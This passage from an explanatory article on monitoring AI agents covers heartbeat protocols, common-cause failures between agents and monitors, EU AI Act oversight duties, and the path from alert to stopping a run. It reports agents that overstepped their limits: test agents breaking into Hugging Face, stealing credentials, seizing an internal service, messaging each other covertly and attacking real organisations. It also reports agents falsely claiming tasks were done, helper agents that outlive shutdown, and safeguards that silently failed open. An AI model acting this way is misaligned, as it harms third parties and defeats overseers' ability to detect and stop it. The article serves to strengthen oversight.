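| The agent reports "healthy", but another agent's calls to it time out | Neither, so the server shows both | No rule yet |
| A guardrail quarantines the agent | The guardrail's | A guardrail or an operator |
| An operator quarantines the agent | The operator's | Only an operator |

The ranking makes sense for quarantine because a compromised agent can't clear its own record. However, the draft's "operator" may be software that acts for a person, such as a coordinating agent that receives alerts from several guardrails and decides what to do. If that coordinator is a language model and makes a mistake, no guardrail can overrule it.

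Quarantine in ASP is also only a status, so other software has to stop sending the agent work and take away its access. An operator can revoke the agent's password for the status server, but this only stops its reports, and the agent may keep running.

In the draft, guardrail agents send heartbeats like other agents, so the server can detect when one fails. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the coordinator then restrict the permissions of the agents the failed guardrail was monitoring until monitoring resumes. This is a partial version of failing closed, because the agents can continue harmless work.

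### Failures that still look healthy

ASP's progress counter counts completed steps, not finished work, so an agent that retries the same failing login every five seconds could raise it 720 times in an hour. Only the optional time limit would catch this. The counter also covers the whole agent, so a stuck task can go unnoticed while another advances. A separate counter for each task, based on results such as confirmed orders, would be less likely to show false progress.

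Task states have a more basic weakness if they come from the model's own account of its work. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested how accurate such accounts are, using a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers. They required agents to end every reply with a tag for the current stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partway through or finished. They then compared the tags with the actual state of the simulated system.

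GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged the task's stage correctly at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Most wrong tags in the middle named a stage that the task had already passed. Some newer models reported accurately in the middle but made errors at the end. In a separate example, an agent declared a task done and the software stopped, although the customer's connection was running at 27.5 megabits per second instead of the required 200.

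The format of the tags mattered as much as their content. Two OpenAI models wrapped their replies in extra formatting, and the program that read the tags often or always rejected those replies. The table gives the share of correct reports.

| Model and reading method | Before acting | Partway through | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, strict | 65.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
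| GPT-6 Astra, strict | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

A strict receiver could not have used any of GPT-6 Astra's reports, although most were correct. Four of the eleven models that ran the full test had a simpler problem, leaving the tag out at least 90% of the time. In a second, scripted test, Wang and colleagues tried reminding the models and telling them the true stage, but these changes generally did not close the gap. They advise against letting a model's reports alone decide whether a task continues.

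ASP doesn't require the model to write the status messages. Ordinary code around the model can send them. For the ordering agent, that code could report a task as complete only after finding the order number in the supplier's system. If the code passes on what the model writes, a false "completed" can't be corrected, because the server must refuse any later change to a completed task. The stall rule also stops applying to that task, as it does after a false "awaiting approval".

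ASP can detect that an agent has gone silent only if the agent has registered with it. An agent may start helper agents, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how these can keep running unseen after someone shuts down the agent that started them. If the helpers never registered, no heartbeats are due from them and nobody notices their silence. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an agent should also shut down its helpers, and that every agent should have a limited lifetime in case this fails.

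The status server can fail too. The draft doesn't require it to send its own heartbeat to the dashboards, so, like Prometheus, the server needs an outside monitor.

ASP has no field results yet. The data on its sample dashboard are invented, and a reference implementation is only a possible next step. Gosmar and colleagues suggest a small trial with two or three agents that would deliberately interrupt status reporting. Other systems also lack data. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating agents and classified 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether a system stays valid over time.

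### HearthNet

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype that uses language-model agents to run a home's lights, speakers and television. Its four agents run on separate devices. A root agent takes the user's requests, two managers control the home's devices, and a fourth agent keeps a shared record of everything that happens.

The root agent marks a manager unresponsive after two consecutive intervals without a heartbeat. ASP's rule is almost the same, but it waits 2.5 intervals, which allows an extra half interval for a late heartbeat to arrive. The paper gives the default as 60 seconds but doesn't make clear whether this is one interval or both, so detection takes either one or two minutes of silence. With the same intervals, ASP would take 75 or 150 seconds.

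In HearthNet, each agent can also leave a "last will" message with the broker, the program that passes messages between agents. The broker publishes this message if the agent's connection drops unexpectedly, which can reveal a crash before the heartbeat timeout does. However, the broker runs on the same small computer as the root agent. If that computer fails, the heartbeat monitor and the last-will messages stop together, and the paper describes no other monitor that would detect the failure.

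The devices are better protected. To change a device, a manager needs a lease from the root agent, which covers one specific change to that device and expires quickly. The device rejects any command whose lease has expired or was issued for an outdated state of the home. If the root agent stops running, the managers therefore soon can't change anything. Leases also limit the harm when the root agent wrongly concludes that a manager has stopped running and gives its task to another, because the first manager's lease soon stops working.

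In live tests, HearthNet rejected all five outdated commands and all five invalid leases. By the formula for repeated demands, five successes out of five still allow a failure rate of up to 45% for each, at 95% confidence. The result is more convincing than that limit alone because the check simply compares stored values, without using a language model. Zhan and colleagues don't report how quickly or reliably the heartbeats revealed a dead agent. They assume that agents may crash but never lie, and they tested only one home.

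How a system responds to a failure it detects is a separate design choice. *Wactorz* (2026), another system that uses heartbeats, restarts a crashed agent automatically. If the agent keeps crashing, the system waits longer before each restart, up to an hour, because the cause is often an outage elsewhere that eventually ends. If an agent's code doesn't compile, the system leaves the agent stopped and notifies the user.

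### When the agent and its monitor fail together

Many developers use one language model to check another. The two may share a provider, a network connection, an account or even the same underlying model, and a fault in any of these can make both fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

An outage in a service that runs language models would likely disable both an agent and its monitor if both depend on that service. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents in such services, but it doesn't measure how often an incident disabled both.

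An outage that stops both an agent and its monitor is often harmless, since an agent without a model can't choose new actions, though a command it has already started may still run. An outage is more dangerous if the agent can switch to a backup provider and the monitor can't, because the agent then continues without supervision. Wu's system, for example, switches automatically among eight providers.

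A similar risk arises when an agent and its monitor share an account's usage limit. An agent caught in a loop may use up the limit, leaving the monitor unable to run when someone needs it. The monitor should therefore have its own limit, and the agent should pause when the monitor stops responding.

Shared blind spots are harder to detect, because the agent and the monitor both keep running. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of tasks and an independent monitor misses 5% of these mistakes, 5 per 10,000 tasks go undetected. If the monitor instead shares a blind spot that covers a fifth of the agent's mistakes, it misses all of that fifth and 5% of the rest. That is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% of the mistakes, or 24 per 10,000 tasks.

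Some evidence suggests that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are correlated, more so among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

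These figures show how often two models agree when both are wrong. They can't replace the 20% in the example, which is the chance that a monitor fails to recognise an agent's mistake. Recognising a bad order may be easier than avoiding one. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the monitor's errors are independent of the agent's.

Using models from different companies helps only if they also receive different information. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 public experiment in which an OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts. An Anthropic model looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The agents shared a file system, so the empty file misled models from both companies.

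A simple check outside the models can avoid both problems. A program that blocks any order above €5,000 doesn't depend on a model provider and isn't affected by persuasive text. But it can't determine whether a €4,000 order makes sense, so it complements a model-based monitor rather than replacing it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Gosmar and colleagues suggest that ASP's history of states could help companies comply with the EU AI Act. The Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure. An agent that orders spare parts would probably not be high-risk, while one that controls a reactor might be.

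Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies and malfunctions, disregard its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

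These duties have not taken effect yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An amendment has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

None of these articles explicitly requires anyone to detect that the monitoring has stopped. They set no heartbeat interval or maximum time for reporting a lost connection. European fire-alarm rules do set time limits, as short as 20 seconds for the best single-path links.

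A regulator could argue that the duty follows from Article 14, because nobody can effectively oversee a system through a frozen screen. A failed log or status display could also count as a malfunction that overseers must be able to notice. But a company could reply that its system had the required logging and oversight functions when it went into service, and that the Act sets no time limit for discovering a failure. Technical standards under the Act could settle this by setting one.

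Until then, a company can at least have its system write heartbeat entries to the log. If the system writes one every minute, a gap in the entries shows to within about a minute when logging stopped.

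## From an alert about an AI system to someone stopping it

A log without gaps still doesn't stop anything. At an AI developer, several steps lie between an agent's harmful action and the moment someone ends its run:

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Software saves what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what came back | Some runs never enter the record |
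| Monitor | A program, often another language model, reads the record and flags suspicious activity | It crashes, falls behind or reads only a sample |
| Severity | The flag gets a grade that determines who hears about it and how soon | A serious flag goes into a queue that someone reads on Mondays |
| Page | Staff on call get a message on their phones | The phone is on silent, or the list of names is out of date |
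| Decision | Someone judges whether the activity is dangerous | They settle on a harmless explanation too early |
| Stop | Someone ends the run and cuts off its access | Another copy of the model is running elsewhere |

If each of the six steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 74% of harmful actions lead to a stop (0.95⁶). Improving the monitor alone to 99% raises this to 77%. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of failures along this path.

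### Approval before an action or review after it

A blocking monitor checks each action before it happens, and the agent has to wait for the result. A reviewing monitor reads the record anywhere from seconds to weeks after the action.

If a blocking monitor stops working and the system fails closed, the agents halt at their next action, and the people waiting for results soon ask why. If a reviewing monitor stops working, the agents continue and the alert queue stays empty. A blocking monitor that fails open has the same problem, and people may trust it more than they should.

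Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new blocking monitor for tests of its models. The monitor is a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, and looks for agents that aggressively probe a test environment, try to leave it, or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a security incident describes a milder version in Codex, the company's coding agent. A second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

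False alarms limit how suspicious a blocking monitor can be. Suppose an agent makes a tool call every 10 seconds during a ten-hour task, or 3,600 calls in all, and the monitor wrongly blocks one harmless call in 1,000. If every block ends the task, the chance that the task finishes is

0.999³⁶⁰⁰ = 2.7%

For nine tasks in ten to finish, the monitor could wrongly block only about one call in 34,000, so it has to concentrate on fairly clear violations.

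A reviewing monitor can flag more actions, because a false alarm only takes up some staff time. It can also judge the whole sequence of actions, which helps when no single step looks bad. But it acts late. If an agent makes a call every ten seconds and someone stops it an hour after it starts to misbehave, it will have made another 360 calls.

A developer could combine the two by making the agent's permission to continue depend on the reviewing monitor. For example, the agent might keep working only while the monitor has read everything the agent did more than ten minutes ago. If the monitor crashes or falls behind, the permission lapses and the agent pauses.

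### OpenAI's two half-hours

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitor that works in stages. First, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of computing power to examine the agent's tool calls, available reasoning and full sequence of activity.

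OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

| Part of the response | Stated time limit |
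|---|---|
| From the harmful action until the monitor surfaces it | None |
| From there to the alert | 30 minutes, as a goal |
| From the page to a decision | 30 minutes |
| From the decision until the activity has stopped | None |

Even if everyone keeps to these limits, an agent may continue for an hour, plus however long the first and last parts take. As with process safety time in a plant, the time available depends on the hazard. Stopping an agent after an hour may be soon enough if it is slowly corrupting a dataset, but far too late if it has just found a working password.

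The pause rule also interrupts harmless runs. If the teams get 20 pages a week, 19 of them false, and can clear four out of five false ones within half an hour, they will have to pause about four harmless runs a week. Researchers who lose time to these pauses will want faster all-clears, and the teams may start clearing alerts on weaker evidence than "conclusively" requires.

Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and a person had to rule on each flag. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

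A page may also go unanswered, and without automatic termination the run continues until someone answers. OpenAI was still working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the paged staff didn't respond within a short time.

Paging three teams only partly solves the problem, because an outage of the paging service would affect all of them at once. Automatically terminating the AI system when nobody answers would also cover such an outage, because no answer would arrive.

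OpenAI estimates that monitoring AI agents takes roughly 20% as much compute as running them, though this varies a lot between workloads. For every 1,000 chips that run monitored agents, the company therefore needs the equivalent of about 200 more for the monitor.

The staged design presumably saves compute, since thoroughly investigating every action could use as much as the agents themselves. But if the first-stage detectors stop passing anything on, the investigators receive nothing, just as they would on a day with no suspicious activity. Feeding a planted example of bad behaviour into the first stage every hour would show whether the detectors were still working. OpenAI's incident report mentions automated probes that will regularly test whether its controls work.

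### Three alerts in 22 days

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's report shows that its staff had received warnings weeks earlier.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observes agents leaving each other messages and an agent using the internet without permission | The report describes none |
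| Saturday 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity | Responders trace it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| Sunday 5 July | Monitoring systems raise an alert after an internal service fails | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service, and they take it offline and rebuild it. Evaluations resume on 7 July |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
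| Sunday 19 July | The security tool flags unusual account activity | Responders begin to stop the runs about five and a half hours later |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to the break-in | It informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

On 27 June, most of the alert path worked. The tool detected the activity, the alert arrived, and the responders correctly identified the source. They also discovered that the agents were passing messages to each other. The path failed when the responders had to decide whether to stop the activity. Knowing that it came from a test of hacking skills may have reassured them, because people expect such a test to look like hacking.

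An alert from such a test is weaker evidence of danger, but it may still justify a pause. Suppose that 2% of these runs get out of control and always trigger the alarm, and that a fifth of the harmless runs trigger it too. After one alert, the chance that the run is out of control is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 9%

If an uncontrolled run does 100 times as much damage as a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the run is uncontrolled is above about 1%. A second independent alert would raise that chance to 34%.

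The August rule might not have changed the decision. The rule depends on whether a flag is a false positive, and the flag of 27 June was correct. But a responder who treats "we know what is causing this" as "this is a false positive" would still let the run continue. OpenAI is also listing behaviours that require escalation and clarifying who may pause a run. Those changes probably matter more in a case like this than paging someone faster.

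Information also failed to reach some leaders within the company. The responders knew about the agents' messages by late June, and another team had seen them in May. But according to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the messages or their significance on 5 and 6 July. At FirstEnergy, too, several people each had part of the evidence.

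The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37 UTC. The timeline doesn't show when someone first read the alert, so it's unclear how much of the delay was waiting and how much was investigation. The next entry after the alert, at 14:43, is a theft of credentials from OpenAI's own systems. Two consecutive half-hour limits would have required a pause by 13:03.

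All three internal alerts came on a weekend. This may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to hold some drills on Sunday mornings.

By 23 July, staff had reported all workloads of the model family involved as shut down. But OpenAI then found another saved version of the model, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. To stop every copy of a model, a developer needs a complete list of where it is running. OpenAI is developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

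OpenAI says that its new monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied this breach closely, and a monitor may do better on a known case than on a new one. The claim also omits how many false pages the monitor would have sent in the same period.

Paging responders is only the fourth of the six steps. The 27 June alert reached responders two weeks before the break-in, but the run continued.

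### Evaluations without live monitoring

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three separate incidents, the earliest in April.

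Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and had identified all three incidents by the second day. The evidence had been available for up to three months. In five of the six runs, the model eventually recognised that its target was a real system, but it stopped for that reason in only one of them. The evaluations lacked real-time log monitoring, which Anthropic says would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In its August post, Anthropic adds that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

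Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to find six bad runs among 141,006. Four of the six belonged to one incident, and the other two incidents had one run each. Even a reviewer who recognised every bad transcript would miss either of those two incidents if its single run was not in the sample.

| Share of transcripts read | Chance of finding at least one bad run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
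|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 98% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling works well for estimating how common a behaviour is. If a single case can do serious harm, the monitor has to read everything in time for someone to act.

Even the full review was limited, because someone had to choose which runs to include. The Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search, which covered about 3,400 times as many records as the first, and a fourth incident, which dated from January but remained undiscovered until August.

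These discoveries weaken a broader argument. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relies partly on its monitoring of transcripts to conclude that serious misbehaviour by its models would come to light. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the company had failed to notice its models attacking real websites until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. (The commentary says that the models had open internet access 141,006 times, whereas Anthropic says only that they *could* have obtained it in those runs.)

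The objection is strong for evaluations, which mostly lacked live monitoring. It is weaker for Anthropic's internal coding agents, which the company already monitored, though with gaps. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic admits that its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computing clusters. In one case, a group of unmonitored agents was discovered only because one of them deleted a lot of other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

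### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic also uses blocking classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the August Risk Report, these classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

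The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so reviewers had nothing to find. When a blocking monitor fails, the agents normally halt, which makes the failure obvious. Here the system failed open, and the contractors' conversations continued as usual. The logs could have served as a backup if they hadn't depended on the same setting. Redundant hardware is vulnerable to the same kind of common-cause failure.

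Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, as part of testing | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last row and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist, which seems the more important conclusion. The review could look for misuse in the old conversations, but not for other switched-off safeguards that nobody knows about.

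The Next Web's account doesn't explain how Anthropic first noticed the gap. The company did receive an outside tip in the same month, April 2026, but it was about a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work.

Counting flags could have exposed the missing classifiers much sooner. The later review flagged an average of three or four transcripts a day. The classifiers may have used different criteria from the review, and tests tend to come in bursts, so a day without a flag would have been weak evidence of a fault. But on a platform with 50,000 users, a month without one should have raised suspicion. It would be even better to send a message that the classifiers should block through every route into the model once a day, so that staff would learn of a missing classifier within a day.

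The people who tried to provoke harmful answers were already sending messages of this kind. They may have been testing the model's own behaviour, in which case they wouldn't have found it odd that nothing was blocked. A test reveals that a safeguard isn't working only if someone knows what it should have done and checks whether it did.

The two companies lost most of their time in different places:

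| Failure | Time until the company noticed | Time from then to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Missing classifiers at Anthropic | About 11 months | Not reported |
| The first three evaluation incidents at Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | Under a day |
| Contractors with an access key at Anthropic | Several weeks | 90 minutes |
| The June compromise at OpenAI | About a day | 23 days |

Faster paging would have made little difference in Anthropic's cases because there was no alert to send. At OpenAI, faster detection in June would have saved at most a day. The last row covers the time from the alert on 27 June to containment on 20 July, including about two days in early July when OpenAI interrupted its evaluations.

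### What the companies had built by the end of August

| Company | In use | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staged monitoring of training by trial and reward, and of evaluations, whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above has tools. It also covers all other use of Astra, a newer model, with tools | Automatic termination when nobody answers a page, and a tool to halt evaluations across the company |
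| Anthropic | Blocking classifiers for its cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, and after-the-fact monitoring of most other internal use of agents | An updated classifier for some training environments that remain paused, and controls that keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards |

Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously. If a run leaves its permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. This seems sensible, since the first three incidents happened in a partner's environment and the partner hadn't noticed them either.

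Most of these measures concern the monitor and the stop. Less information is public about the steps in between, such as how often a test page goes unanswered or how long a typical investigation takes. OpenAI's 30-minute figure is a goal, so it is little evidence of how long the slowest responses take.

### Safety cases that depend on someone answering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and researchers are now debating how to apply them to the most advanced AI systems.

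An argument of this kind can fail if it assumes a safeguard is running. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still missing from the feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, that report rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as very low and did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised that rating to low.

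If a safety case relies on monitoring, it should therefore include evidence for each step from the record to the stop. For example:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The monitor sees every run | A daily comparison between the runs that used computing power and the runs that the monitor read |
| The monitor flags dangerous activity | Planted transcripts, sent through every route |
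| A page reaches someone who can act | Unannounced test pages, including at night and at weekends |
| That person makes the right decision | Drills with realistic alerts, some of which have a plausible but wrong explanation |
| The activity stops | Timed shutdowns of real runs, followed by a search for surviving copies |

The first comparison takes little effort and could reveal gaps like those at Anthropic, as long as the two lists come from separate systems. If the monitor supplies both, a run it missed will be missing from both.

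Drills with people are expensive, so a developer can't run many. Supporting a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row, or almost six years at one drill a week. Supporting a rate below 10% takes 29, or about seven months. By then, though, the staff, the models and the monitor will all have changed, so the earliest drills would be weaker evidence about the current system.
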